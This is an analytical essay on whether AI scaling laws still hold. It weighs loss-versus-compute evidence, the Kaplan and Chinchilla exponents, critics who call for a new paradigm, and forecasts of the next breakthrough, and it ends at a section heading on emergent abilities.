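OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, so neither the flat stretch nor the steep one tests a scaling law. An unchanged loss after GPT-4 would mean that the recipe had improved if the later models used less compute, but it would mean a serious shortfall if they used far more. Raschka would like to see "the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". The steep fall in 2026 is equally ambiguous. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and Boaz Barak, a researcher there, summarised the process as making the number smaller "with clever ideas".

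The measurements also have weaknesses. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the whole text equally well. A larger share of code in the training data would lower the loss on code without making the model better at everything else. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so nobody knows how far models are from it.

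Microsoft soon measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company had now reached a loss well below GPT-4's, though Microsoft didn't relate its figure to compute in the announcement either.

### What the companies have at stake

Altman, Amodei, Vinyals and Meta all spoke for companies that sell AI or need investors to pay for it, and Vinyals and Meta were also promoting new products. Pachocki's case is slightly different because he published his figures to argue for limits on development, even though he acknowledged that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. But his proposal depends on people believing that pretraining is advancing quickly.

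Defenders can reply that these companies would be the first to suffer from a bad extrapolation. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quotes Amodei's warning that if forecasts of AI's growth are off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". Laboratories also use scaling laws in their own work, and a company that fits them badly wastes money on every large run. Weng (2026), formerly of OpenAI, writes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that the laws are fundamentally about how to divide scarce compute between model size and data, and devotes part of the article to how tricky they are to fit in practice.

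This is a good reason to think the companies know their own curves, but a weaker reason to trust their public statements, since a company can measure carefully and publish only what suits it. Amodei's warning also concerns business growth rather than a model's loss, and he gave it to explain why Anthropic was spending cautiously. He can be confident the next model will be better without knowing when customers will pay for it.

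OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss remains the best public example of the evidence this view needs, a predicted loss that can be compared with the measured one. Altman, Vinyals, Meta and Pachocki gave no such pair for a later large model.

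## The view that a new paradigm is needed

Some people think AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a different kind of network or a different way of training one, because they think the loss curves have flattened. Someone can also think so while accepting that every loss curve holds. The phrase "AI needs a new paradigm" covers three separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

| Claim | What it says about scaling | What would count against it |
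|---|---|---|
| Flattening | More scale now brings too little, so something else must take over | Large models that match the curve fitted to smaller ones |
| Missing ability | Scaling keeps working but will never produce some human ability | A scaled-up model that has the ability |
| Faster route | Scaling would get there, but another method would get there sooner | Alternatives that do worse than transformers at equal cost |

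### Who claims what

Yann LeCun argues that large language models (LLMs) lack an ability that scaling alone won't give them. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," as quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer. His statement is compatible with larger models continuing to improve.

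Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising critic because defenders of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build human knowledge into a machine. He considers large language models a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel restated his argument that these models can't learn on the job, so learning continually will take a new architecture, however large they become. Patel replied a week later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, so a pretrained model could be the foundation for what Sutton wants. Sutton has since sounded a little milder, and now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia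 Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Ilya Sutskever said gains from pretraining had plateaued. A year later, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Three days after the interview, he clarified on X that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

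Sutskever does expect value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient. A reasoning model may take thousands of steps before a program grades its answer, and in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever says that developers could get the same results without one, but more slowly.

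Gary Marcus has argued both that the gains from scaling are flattening and that the models are missing an ability. In March 2026 he presented Sam Altman as a convert, in a post titled *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The post drew on a remark Altman made to students at a Stanford hackathon in February, when someone asked which undervalued area of AI might suddenly take off. Altman said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as that of transformers over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading recurrent design before 2017). Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives nearly the same wording. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told the same audience that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI.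 Altman was predicting a further large gain, and Marcus added the "need" in his headline.

Altman later returned to Stanford and called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He also admitted that the models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgement, which is closer to Marcus's position than the sentence Marcus quoted.

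Marcus also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have given up on scaling, but doesn't quote him. At an Axios conference in December 2025, Hassabis said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, but that he suspected AGI would also take one or two further breakthroughs. He therefore belongs with those who suspect scaling alone won't be enough.

### Do people learn in a better way?

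These critics most often mention the ability to learn a lot from little. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Both Patel and Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career. As an example from practice, Sutskever described a coding model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

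He offered two explanations for such lapses. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or developers may choose tasks for this training that resemble the benchmarks on which they want to look good. Developers could fix a poor choice of tasks without a new paradigm, so the case for one depends on whether models would still generalise badly after training on better tasks.

Sutskever argues that evolution can't fully explain why people learn so quickly. He accepts that it prepared them for sight and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, which helps to explain why a teenager needs only about ten hours of practice. But evolution had no time to prepare anyone for mathematics or programming, and people learn those robustly too, so he concludes that people have a better learning method. The argument is reasonable but not decisive,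 because a person who takes up programming already has language and years of experience with cause and effect. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can test them.

Self-driving cars provide a rough measure of the gap. The Transformer article reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours of driving for a Florida licence, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. This comparison overstates the gap, because Waymo's total counts every mile its cars have driven, not the minimum they needed. Still, Waymo's system learns from experience and isn't a language model, so abandoning language models would not by itself remove the need for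 so much data.

### What the alternatives have shown

A world model is a system that learns how its surroundings work and predicts what an action will lead to. LeCun's version uses the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the next token, and a comparable video model would predict every pixel. JEPA instead compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts only that description. For a street scene, the description could omit the flicker of leaves but keep where the cars are going. LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and tests plans inside the world model before carrying them out.

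Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the main result so far. A robot running it moved particular objects on command, although it had not seen them before. Transformer adds that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Other world models already generate realistic images and help train self-driving cars. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers, so its novelty is in what the network learns to predict. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that can also plan abstract work, such as entering a new market.

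Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns throughout its life from its own trial and error instead of from a fixed body of human text. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build one. They start from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must constantly revise what it has learned. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew when it learns something new. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton calls this "totally curable" with an algorithm named continual backprop, and that the lab's goal is a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning. The goal itself is little evidence that the algorithm works at that scale.

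Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic, which is roughly what Marcus favours. In the 1970s, researchers tried building AI from rules alone. They asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but these left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. The combined approach has done better. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved olympiad geometry problems by pairing a language model with a program for formal deduction. The boundary between neurosymbolic systems and the current paradigm is blurred, since AlphaGeometry uses a language model and RLVR relies on a program to check a network's answers.

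These results show that the alternatives can do some things well, but none compares an alternative with a large language model on the same broad set of tasks at equal cost. That comparison is needed to support the claim that the alternatives are a faster route.

### What 475 researchers thought

Critics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 alongside a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). The survey asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would achieve AGI. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reports that 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

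Of the 475 people in the sample, about 67% worked in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the people who train the largest models were at most a small part of it. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, notes that 36% of them, or about 170 people, answered its questions. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the margin of sampling error would be about six percentage points, too small to overturn the majority. But people who chose the AGI theme may think differently from those who skipped it.

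Respondents could have answered "unlikely" because they thought the scaling curves were flattening or because they thought the models lacked an ability. The panel leaned towards missing abilities. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular episodes and causal reasoning. The Decoder also reports that 60% of survey respondents expected human-like thinking to require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, so many had a particular alternative in mind.

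Landymore's headline says that companies are pouring billions into a dead end. The survey didn't ask whether the spending would pay off, and a system that falls short of AGI may still earn back its cost. Respondents were also judging AI as it stood in early 2025 or before. The survey is decent evidence that academic researchers doubted at the time that scaling would be enough to reach AGI, but weak evidence about how models have scaled since.

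### Alexander's 25%

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even if the critics are right that AGI requires a new paradigm, that would not make it remote. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance of it within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gave a 25% chance within five years.

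These figures follow from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. Suppose t years have passed and they make up a fraction f of the whole gap. The remaining wait is then t(1 - f)/f. It is at most x years if f is at least t/(t + x), and since f is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one,

P(next breakthrough within x years) = x / (t + x)

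With t = 9 and x = 3 this gives 3/12, or 25%, and with t = 16 and x = 5 it gives 24%, so Alexander's arithmetic is correct.

The assumption is less secure. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the formula would have given a 75% chance of a comparable advance within three years, but nothing on Alexander's list of landmarks falls in that period. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron and a year before deep learning arrived, it would have given 7%. Two cases can't refute a rule about probabilities, but they show that it gives high odds just after a breakthrough and lower odds the longer the wait has lasted.

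If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one within three years is 1 - e^(-3r). The estimate of r from Alexander's list varies greatly depending on which landmarks count as breakthroughs.

| Advances counted | Record up to 2026 | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the transformer, since 1967 | 2 in 59 years | 10% |
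| The transformer, since 2010 | 1 in 16 years | 17% |
| The transformer, RLHF and chain-of-thought reasoning, since 2010 | 3 in 16 years | 43% |

His 25% is within this range, so it is a reasonable guess, but the estimate depends more on the choice of landmarks than on the formula. It is also the chance of some advance as large as the transformer, which might not supply the missing ability. If half of such advances would supply it, the chance falls to about 12%.

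Alexander expects a new paradigm to be fully used soon after it is invented. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. Sutskever's account of past breakthroughs partly supports him. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. But Sutskever agreed when Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had validated it at increasing scale. Researchers can't easily recognize a promising idea at first, and large computers would help less if the new method learned from experience in the world, which takes time to collect.

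Astral Codex Ten adds that if scaling stops producing gains, the leading companies will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have and then resume progress. This prediction holds only if one of those proposals works.

### Does success use up new ideas?

One objection to Alexander is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* found that the average team size and the number of citations both grew in publications from 1983 to 2023, as one would expect if each new result took more work. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown faster than almost any field before it.

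Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) challenge this reply in an October 2026 preprint, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They argue that extra researchers help little if they all work on the same thing. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract. For each year, they calculated the keywords' Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all keywords are equally common and approaches one when a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, but from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, it rose from 0.26 to 0.33.

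Lu and colleagues also counted ideas, treating each noun as one. A noun became an established idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it died after three years below that standard. After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas grew towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The curve for large language models has already begun to bend downwards, though they say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim.

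The narrowing of attention looks real, but its cause is uncertain. A paper published in mid-2017 can hardly have redirected all of computer science that year, and Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that computing power, investment and commercial demand were growing at the same time. The keyword measure also didn't change after AlexNet, so only one of the breakthroughs fits the pattern on that measure.

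Lu and colleagues sorted authors into AI, systems and theory and found that 53.81% of 918,862 moves between these subfields ended in AI. The figure is weaker than it sounds, because up to half of all moves would have ended in AI even if as many people had left it as entered it. It does imply a net flow into AI, but it covers all 36 years, and the flow began long before the transformer.

The study has a more basic problem as a test of Alexander's forecast, because it counts words rather than breakthroughs. Popular AI notes that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that the study misses much unpublished industrial research. According to the preprint, there have been three major breakthroughs in 14 years, about five years apart, so concentration has not visibly delayed one yet. Its evidence gives reason to doubt that the number of researchers measures the breadth of their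 search, and therefore to trust Alexander's constant pace less, but it doesn't provide an estimate of a slower pace.

Sutskever gives a similar account from inside the industry. He told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until there were more companies than ideas.

Altman and Alexander both hope that AI will help with the search. Altman's best example is an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture, but people had already posed that problem, and a new paradigm would require someone to pose a different one. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, are pessimistic about this, based on a large evaluation with working scientists. Honglin Bao and James Evans worked on both this paper and the study of 7.2 million papers, so the two warnings are not independent. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring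 the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, observe that most evaluations judge LLM research ideas one at a time, for novelty or feasibility. A model could do well on those tests while proposing the same few ideas to everyone, which would narrow the search further.

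## Does pretraining loss still fall as the power laws predict?

In published measurements, pretraining loss still falls as the power laws predict, provided one first subtracts the irreducible loss. But the published curve that extends furthest ends at GPT-4, and researchers have twice had to correct the constants that describe how fast the loss falls. Critics and defenders of scaling often quote different constants and apply them to different quantities, so one side can claim that halving the loss takes about a thousand times the compute while the other calculates 64 times.

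### Two corrections to the first law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the total loss, without an irreducible term. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) lists their exponent as 0.050. At that rate a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

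Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised both results in the Chinchilla study. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which A/N^α is the size term and B/D^β the data term. They estimated the irreducible loss E at 1.69 and β at 0.28, and their exponent for compute, 0.154, implies an α of about 0.34. They concluded that model and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

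Much of the disagreement about model size arose because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with transformers of only two layers. When they left the embeddings out, the best model size grew as C^0.74, and when they included them, size and data grew almost equally. Porian and colleagues had found in 2024 that the learning-rate schedule and optimizer tuning also contributed to the disagreement. Developers who followed the 2020 advice trained models that were too large on too little text, so their loss was higher than it needed to be for the compute they used.

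The second correction concerned the constants. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data points and fitted the formula again. Their data exponent was 0.37 instead of 0.28, according to Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*. That is a large change in practice, because halving the data term takes 12 times as much text at the old exponent and 6.5 times as much at the new one. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the reconstructed data once more, leaving out five outliers, and obtained

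L = 1.82 + 478/N^0.347 + 2,144/D^0.367

### From model size and data to compute

The exponent for compute follows from the other two. Since C = 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can only enlarge the model by training it on less text. The best division is the one at which a 1% larger model and 1% more text would reduce the loss by the same amount:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

N^α and D^β must therefore grow in proportion to each other. Together with the fixed product of N and D, this gives

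N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting either result back into the formula for the loss shows how the reducible part falls along the best path:

L - E ∝ C^(-αβ/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, the exponent is 0.178. It is about half as large as α or β because each increase in compute is split between a larger model and more text.

At Chinchilla's scale, a budget of 6 × 10²³ operations, the refitted formula gives a best model of about 75 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion parameters DeepMind chose. The size term is 0.080 and the data term 0.076, so the reducible loss is about 0.16 out of a total of 1.97, and the remaining 92% is the irreducible floor.

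The floor is uncertain, however. The original estimate of 1.69 and the refitted 1.82 differ by 0.13, nearly as much as all the reducible loss in this example. If the original estimate were right, 0.28 of the total loss of 1.97 would be reducible.

The formula is also open to doubt. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that it has no theoretical basis and that it fits DeepMind's data less well than separate curves for each model size. The data exponents of those curves mostly range from 0.3 to 0.6. When they replaced the formula with a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D, they got a compute exponent of 0.16. The second decimal place of these exponents is not very reliable.

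### A thousand times the compute, or 64 times

In 2025 Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued that the power-law exponents are too small for scaling to be sustainable. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) restate and defend the argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. Halving a quantity that falls as C^(-a), where C is compute, takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. They put the exponents of language models between 0.05 and 0.10, so halving takes 1,024 times the compute at 0.10 and over a million times at 0.05. They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists regard as slow to converge even though it needs only four times the work to halve its error. They accept that there is formally no wall, since the loss keeps falling, but they consider the energy use unsustainable.

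Their arithmetic is correct, but exponents this small come from fits to the total loss without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues, who warned against such fits, found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for six models from the open Pythia family. Ferbach and colleagues report the same effect in larger studies. DeepMind's data give an exponent of about 0.05 for the total loss and 0.154 for the reducible loss. For GPT-4, Ferbach and colleagues obtained 0.067 and 0.120 from points they read off OpenAI's published chart.

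Liu and Gore put the exponent relating reducible loss to compute at one sixth, so halving that loss takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute. That is enough to train a model eight times as large on eight times as much text. The table starts with a reducible loss of 1.00, on top of an assumed irreducible loss of 1.80. The last column gives the local exponent, which is the percentage by which total loss falls when compute grows by 1%.

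| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Local exponent of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 2.48 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 2.26 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 2.12 | 0.025 |

Over the three tenfold increases, the reducible loss falls by 68%, but the total loss falls by only 24%. Fitting a power law to the total loss without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.04. That would suggest very slow progress, even though the reducible loss exactly follows a much steeper power law.

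Succi and colleagues reply that this correction doesn't rescue scaling, because the floor, which they call the pedestal, dominates at the sizes that matter. They were answering an earlier paper by Gore and two co-authors. Their argument uses the same local exponent, which for a curve with a floor is

local exponent = a × (L - E)/L

As a model improves, the reducible share of its loss, (L - E)/L, shrinks, and the local exponent shrinks with it. They calculate that the floor, E, becomes the largest part of the loss at quite modest sizes. The refitted Chinchilla constants support this, since the size term drops below the floor at about 9 million parameters and the data term at about 230 million tokens, far below the scale of any modern language model. In the Chinchilla example above, the local exponent is only 0.014, so doubling the compute would lower the total loss by about 1%.

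So the two sides are halving different quantities. The figure of 1,024 applies to the total loss on a curve with no floor. If there is a floor at 1.82, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 1.97, so the figure is too optimistic. For the reducible loss, it is 16 times too high if Liu and Gore's exponent is right.

The critics of Coveney and Succi have the better case about which quantity to measure. Succi and colleagues compare the total loss to the error in a numerical simulation, which should vanish as the grid becomes finer. But even a perfect language model would have a loss of E, so the right comparison is with the reducible loss, the part above E, which does shrink towards zero under the fitted law.

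Succi and colleagues are right that the remaining gains are small in absolute terms. In the Chinchilla example, 64 times the compute would reduce the loss by only about 0.08. Their conclusion about energy, however, assumes that methods and hardware do not improve. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guessed, the same spending would buy 64 times as much effective compute after three years. His guess may be too high, but any estimate of the cost should include some improvement.

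### How firm is one sixth?

Liu and Gore's exponent agrees well with DeepMind's data but less well with other data. The table gives the compute needed to halve the reducible loss at each exponent.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Chinchilla data, refitted formula | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Chinchilla data, neural network fit | 0.16 | 76 times |
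| Liu and Gore's theory | 0.167 | 64 times |
| GPT-4, read off OpenAI's chart | 0.120 | about 320 times |
| Ferbach and colleagues' own models | 0.065 | about 43,000 times |

The exponent in the last row, which looks alarmingly low, depends on where the fit places the floor. Ferbach and colleagues obtained 0.065 with a floor of about 1.0, much lower than the estimates for DeepMind's data. A lower floor counts more of the loss as reducible, so the exponent has to be smaller to match the same measurements. An exponent for reducible loss therefore means little without its floor. When Ferbach and colleagues capped the floor at different values, counting compute in a slightly different way, they found exponents from 0.048, with the floor near zero, to 0.074, with the floor at 1.05.

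Liu and Gore tested their exponents on the Chinchilla, Pythia and Farseer model families. They mostly fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, so a good fit shows that those values are compatible with the data but doesn't rule out nearby ones. They call the idea a hypothesis that needs more verification.

### Why the loss follows a power law

A theory that explained the exponents could settle which of these values to expect at larger scale. Researchers have proposed several such theories but disagree about whether the exponents depend on the data.

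The most common explanation starts from the patterns in the data. Suppose the k-th most important pattern contributes an amount proportional to k^(-(1+s)) to the loss. If a model has learned the n most important patterns, the contributions of the rest add up to roughly n^(-s). If the number of patterns a model can learn grows with its size, the loss falls as a power law in size. This is the mathematical version of the idea, shared by Sara Hooker and Amodei, that larger models mostly learn rarer patterns. The exponent depends on how quickly the patterns' importance falls off.

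Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned two measurable properties of text into a prediction in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They reason that a model can use an earlier word only if it has seen enough text to tell a real correlation from chance. Correlations between tokens weaken with their distance n as n^(-β), where β is now a property of the text. Random noise in the estimated correlations shrinks as D^(-1/2). The greatest distance at which a model can use correlations therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, in turn, approaches its minimum as n^(-γ) when the model can look n tokens back. Combining the two gives

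reducible loss ∝ D^(-γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185. The prediction for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Transformers they trained from scratch on these texts followed the predicted slopes without further fitting. However, the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and the researchers leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. The predicted exponents are also well below the 0.28 to 0.37 found in DeepMind's data.

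Sharma and Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation, which Succi and colleagues favour. It assumes that the data lie on a surface with d independent directions, which takes about s^(-d) cells of width s to cover. If the model fits a straight line or plane within each cell, its squared error is proportional to s⁴, so with N cells the error falls as N^(-4/d). Succi and colleagues take d to be around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. They expect even smaller exponents where the underlying function is rough, as in turbulent flow. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

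Their own experiments are evidence against the assumption that a power law in the loss must come from one in the data. They generated sequences by random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. The loss of transformers trained to predict the next point followed a power law, even though neither the network nor the walks contained one.

They then trained transformers on increasingly simplified imitations of language, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. At least in models this small, simplifying the text left the data exponent near 0.5 but raised the model-size exponent from about 0.5 for real text to nearly 1.0 for the simplest version.

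Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data at all. They trace each one to a feature of the transformer or its training:

- The softmax function makes progress slow down as a model becomes confident, so this part of the loss falls with training time to the power of one third.
- A model stores more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions, and the overlap between them causes an error that falls in proportion to width.
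- Successive layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which leaves an error that falls in proportion to depth.

The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so the loss due to model size falls with an exponent of one third. The loss due to data falls with the same exponent because a model that sees each text once takes more training steps as the data grow. Liu and Gore infer that the number of steps limits training more than the supply of text does. With both exponents, α and β, equal to one third, the compute exponent, αβ/(α+β), is one sixth.

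This is hard to reconcile with the doubling of the size exponent in Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments. Changing how they scaled the network's initial weights and learning rates also moved that exponent for real text from about 0.35 to 0.5. Liu and Gore could answer that their theory describes large, well-trained models and that two layers are too few. They also suggest that language statistics govern the early stage of training and the mechanisms in their theory govern the later stage, which would be compatible with Cagnetta and colleagues' smaller exponents. That is possible, but nobody has yet shown where the early stage would end.

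If the exponents are fixed, better data and methods can only lower the coefficients. Each improvement then reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale, unless a different architecture changes the exponent. Optimizer experiments by Ferbach and colleagues fit this. The standard optimizer needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new one to reach the same loss, but all five optimizers they compared had almost identical exponents at large scale.

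### Evidence of a bend

The same experiments provide the clearest published claim that the loss curve itself bends. Ferbach and colleagues trained transformers with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, at 20 tokens per parameter. They found that a single power law missed some of the curvature and added a second one:

L = a + b·C^(-c) + e·C^(-f)

The first power law accounts for most of the improvement at small scale, and the second for most of it later. The reported exponent is about 0.115 at first and about 0.032 afterwards. A developer who extrapolated from the early regime would expect much more improvement than larger models deliver, which is the shortfall that critics of scaling have in mind.

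But the bend depends on whether the compute count includes embeddings. When Ferbach and colleagues included them, the two exponents were 0.21 and 0.03, and the double power law fitted far better than the single one, leaving 0.004% of the variance unexplained rather than 0.29%. When they left embeddings out, the two fitted equally well, each leaving about 0.02% unexplained. Embeddings make up 85% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 10% in their largest, so including them changes the horizontal axis most at the small end and makes the early part of the curve look steeper. The same counting choice separated Kaplan's results from Chinchilla's.

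A second difficulty is that the double power law puts the loss floor at 0.106, which seems implausibly low. It would mean that an ideal model could typically give the correct next token of a web page a probability of 90%. If the true floor is much higher, the second power law partly describes the loss flattening as it nears the floor. In the earlier example with a floor of 1.80, the local exponent of the total loss fell from 0.060 to 0.025 even though the reducible loss had no bend.

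Different fits to these measurements also give quite different forecasts. The next table applies three of their fitted formulas, all with embeddings included, within the range they measured and at 10,000 times the compute. A petaflop-hour is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and they estimate that training GPT-4 took more than a million petaflop-hours.

| Fitted curve | Loss at 100 petaflop-hours | Loss at 1 million petaflop-hours |
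|---|---|---|
| Single power law, floor near zero | 2.58 | 1.66 |
| Single power law, floor of 1.05 | 2.58 | 1.82 |
| Double power law, floor of 0.11 | 2.59 | 1.90 |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable where there are data but differ by up to 0.24 at the scale of GPT-4. Data from models of up to 2.6 billion parameters therefore can't show whether the loss curve bends for much larger models.

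OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 is better evidence on that point because it covers about ten orders of magnitude in compute. Ferbach and colleagues found that a single power law with a floor explains 99.99% of the variance in the points they read off it. A strong bend in the curve below GPT-4's scale should have made this fit worse. But the chart has few points and shows the loss on OpenAI's own code rather than ordinary text.

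The loss curve could still bend at larger scale. Caballero and colleagues found in 2023 that neural networks' performance often passes smoothly from one power law to another, and simplified mathematical models of training also produce sums of power laws. There is less evidence that the loss is rapidly levelling off. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which approach their floor much faster. For their two-layer models trained on language, the power law's average squared error was 11 times smaller than the exponential's when they varied model size and 53 times smaller when they varied the amount of data.

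OpenAI never disclosed the constants of GPT-4's scaling curve, and curves of loss against compute for later frontier models are unpublished. OpenAI's later series of losses can't replace them because it is organized by date rather than compute.

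## Does a lower loss still buy more capability?

A lower loss usually still brings more capability, as long as the training data stay the same. But a fall in loss doesn't determine which tasks a model will get better at, or when. The loss is an average over every token of the test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Slightly better guesses in millions of ordinary sentences can lower it as much as learning to multiply would. But a task score often depends on a few tokens that all have to be right.

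Researchers forecast task scores in two main ways. In the two-step method, they first fit the loss to compute and then fit the task score to the loss, usually with an S-shaped curve. They often measure the loss on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that constants fitted for one model and benchmark don't carry over to others. The direct method fits the score to compute without using the loss. Both methods have trouble when the small models can't do the task at all.

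### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

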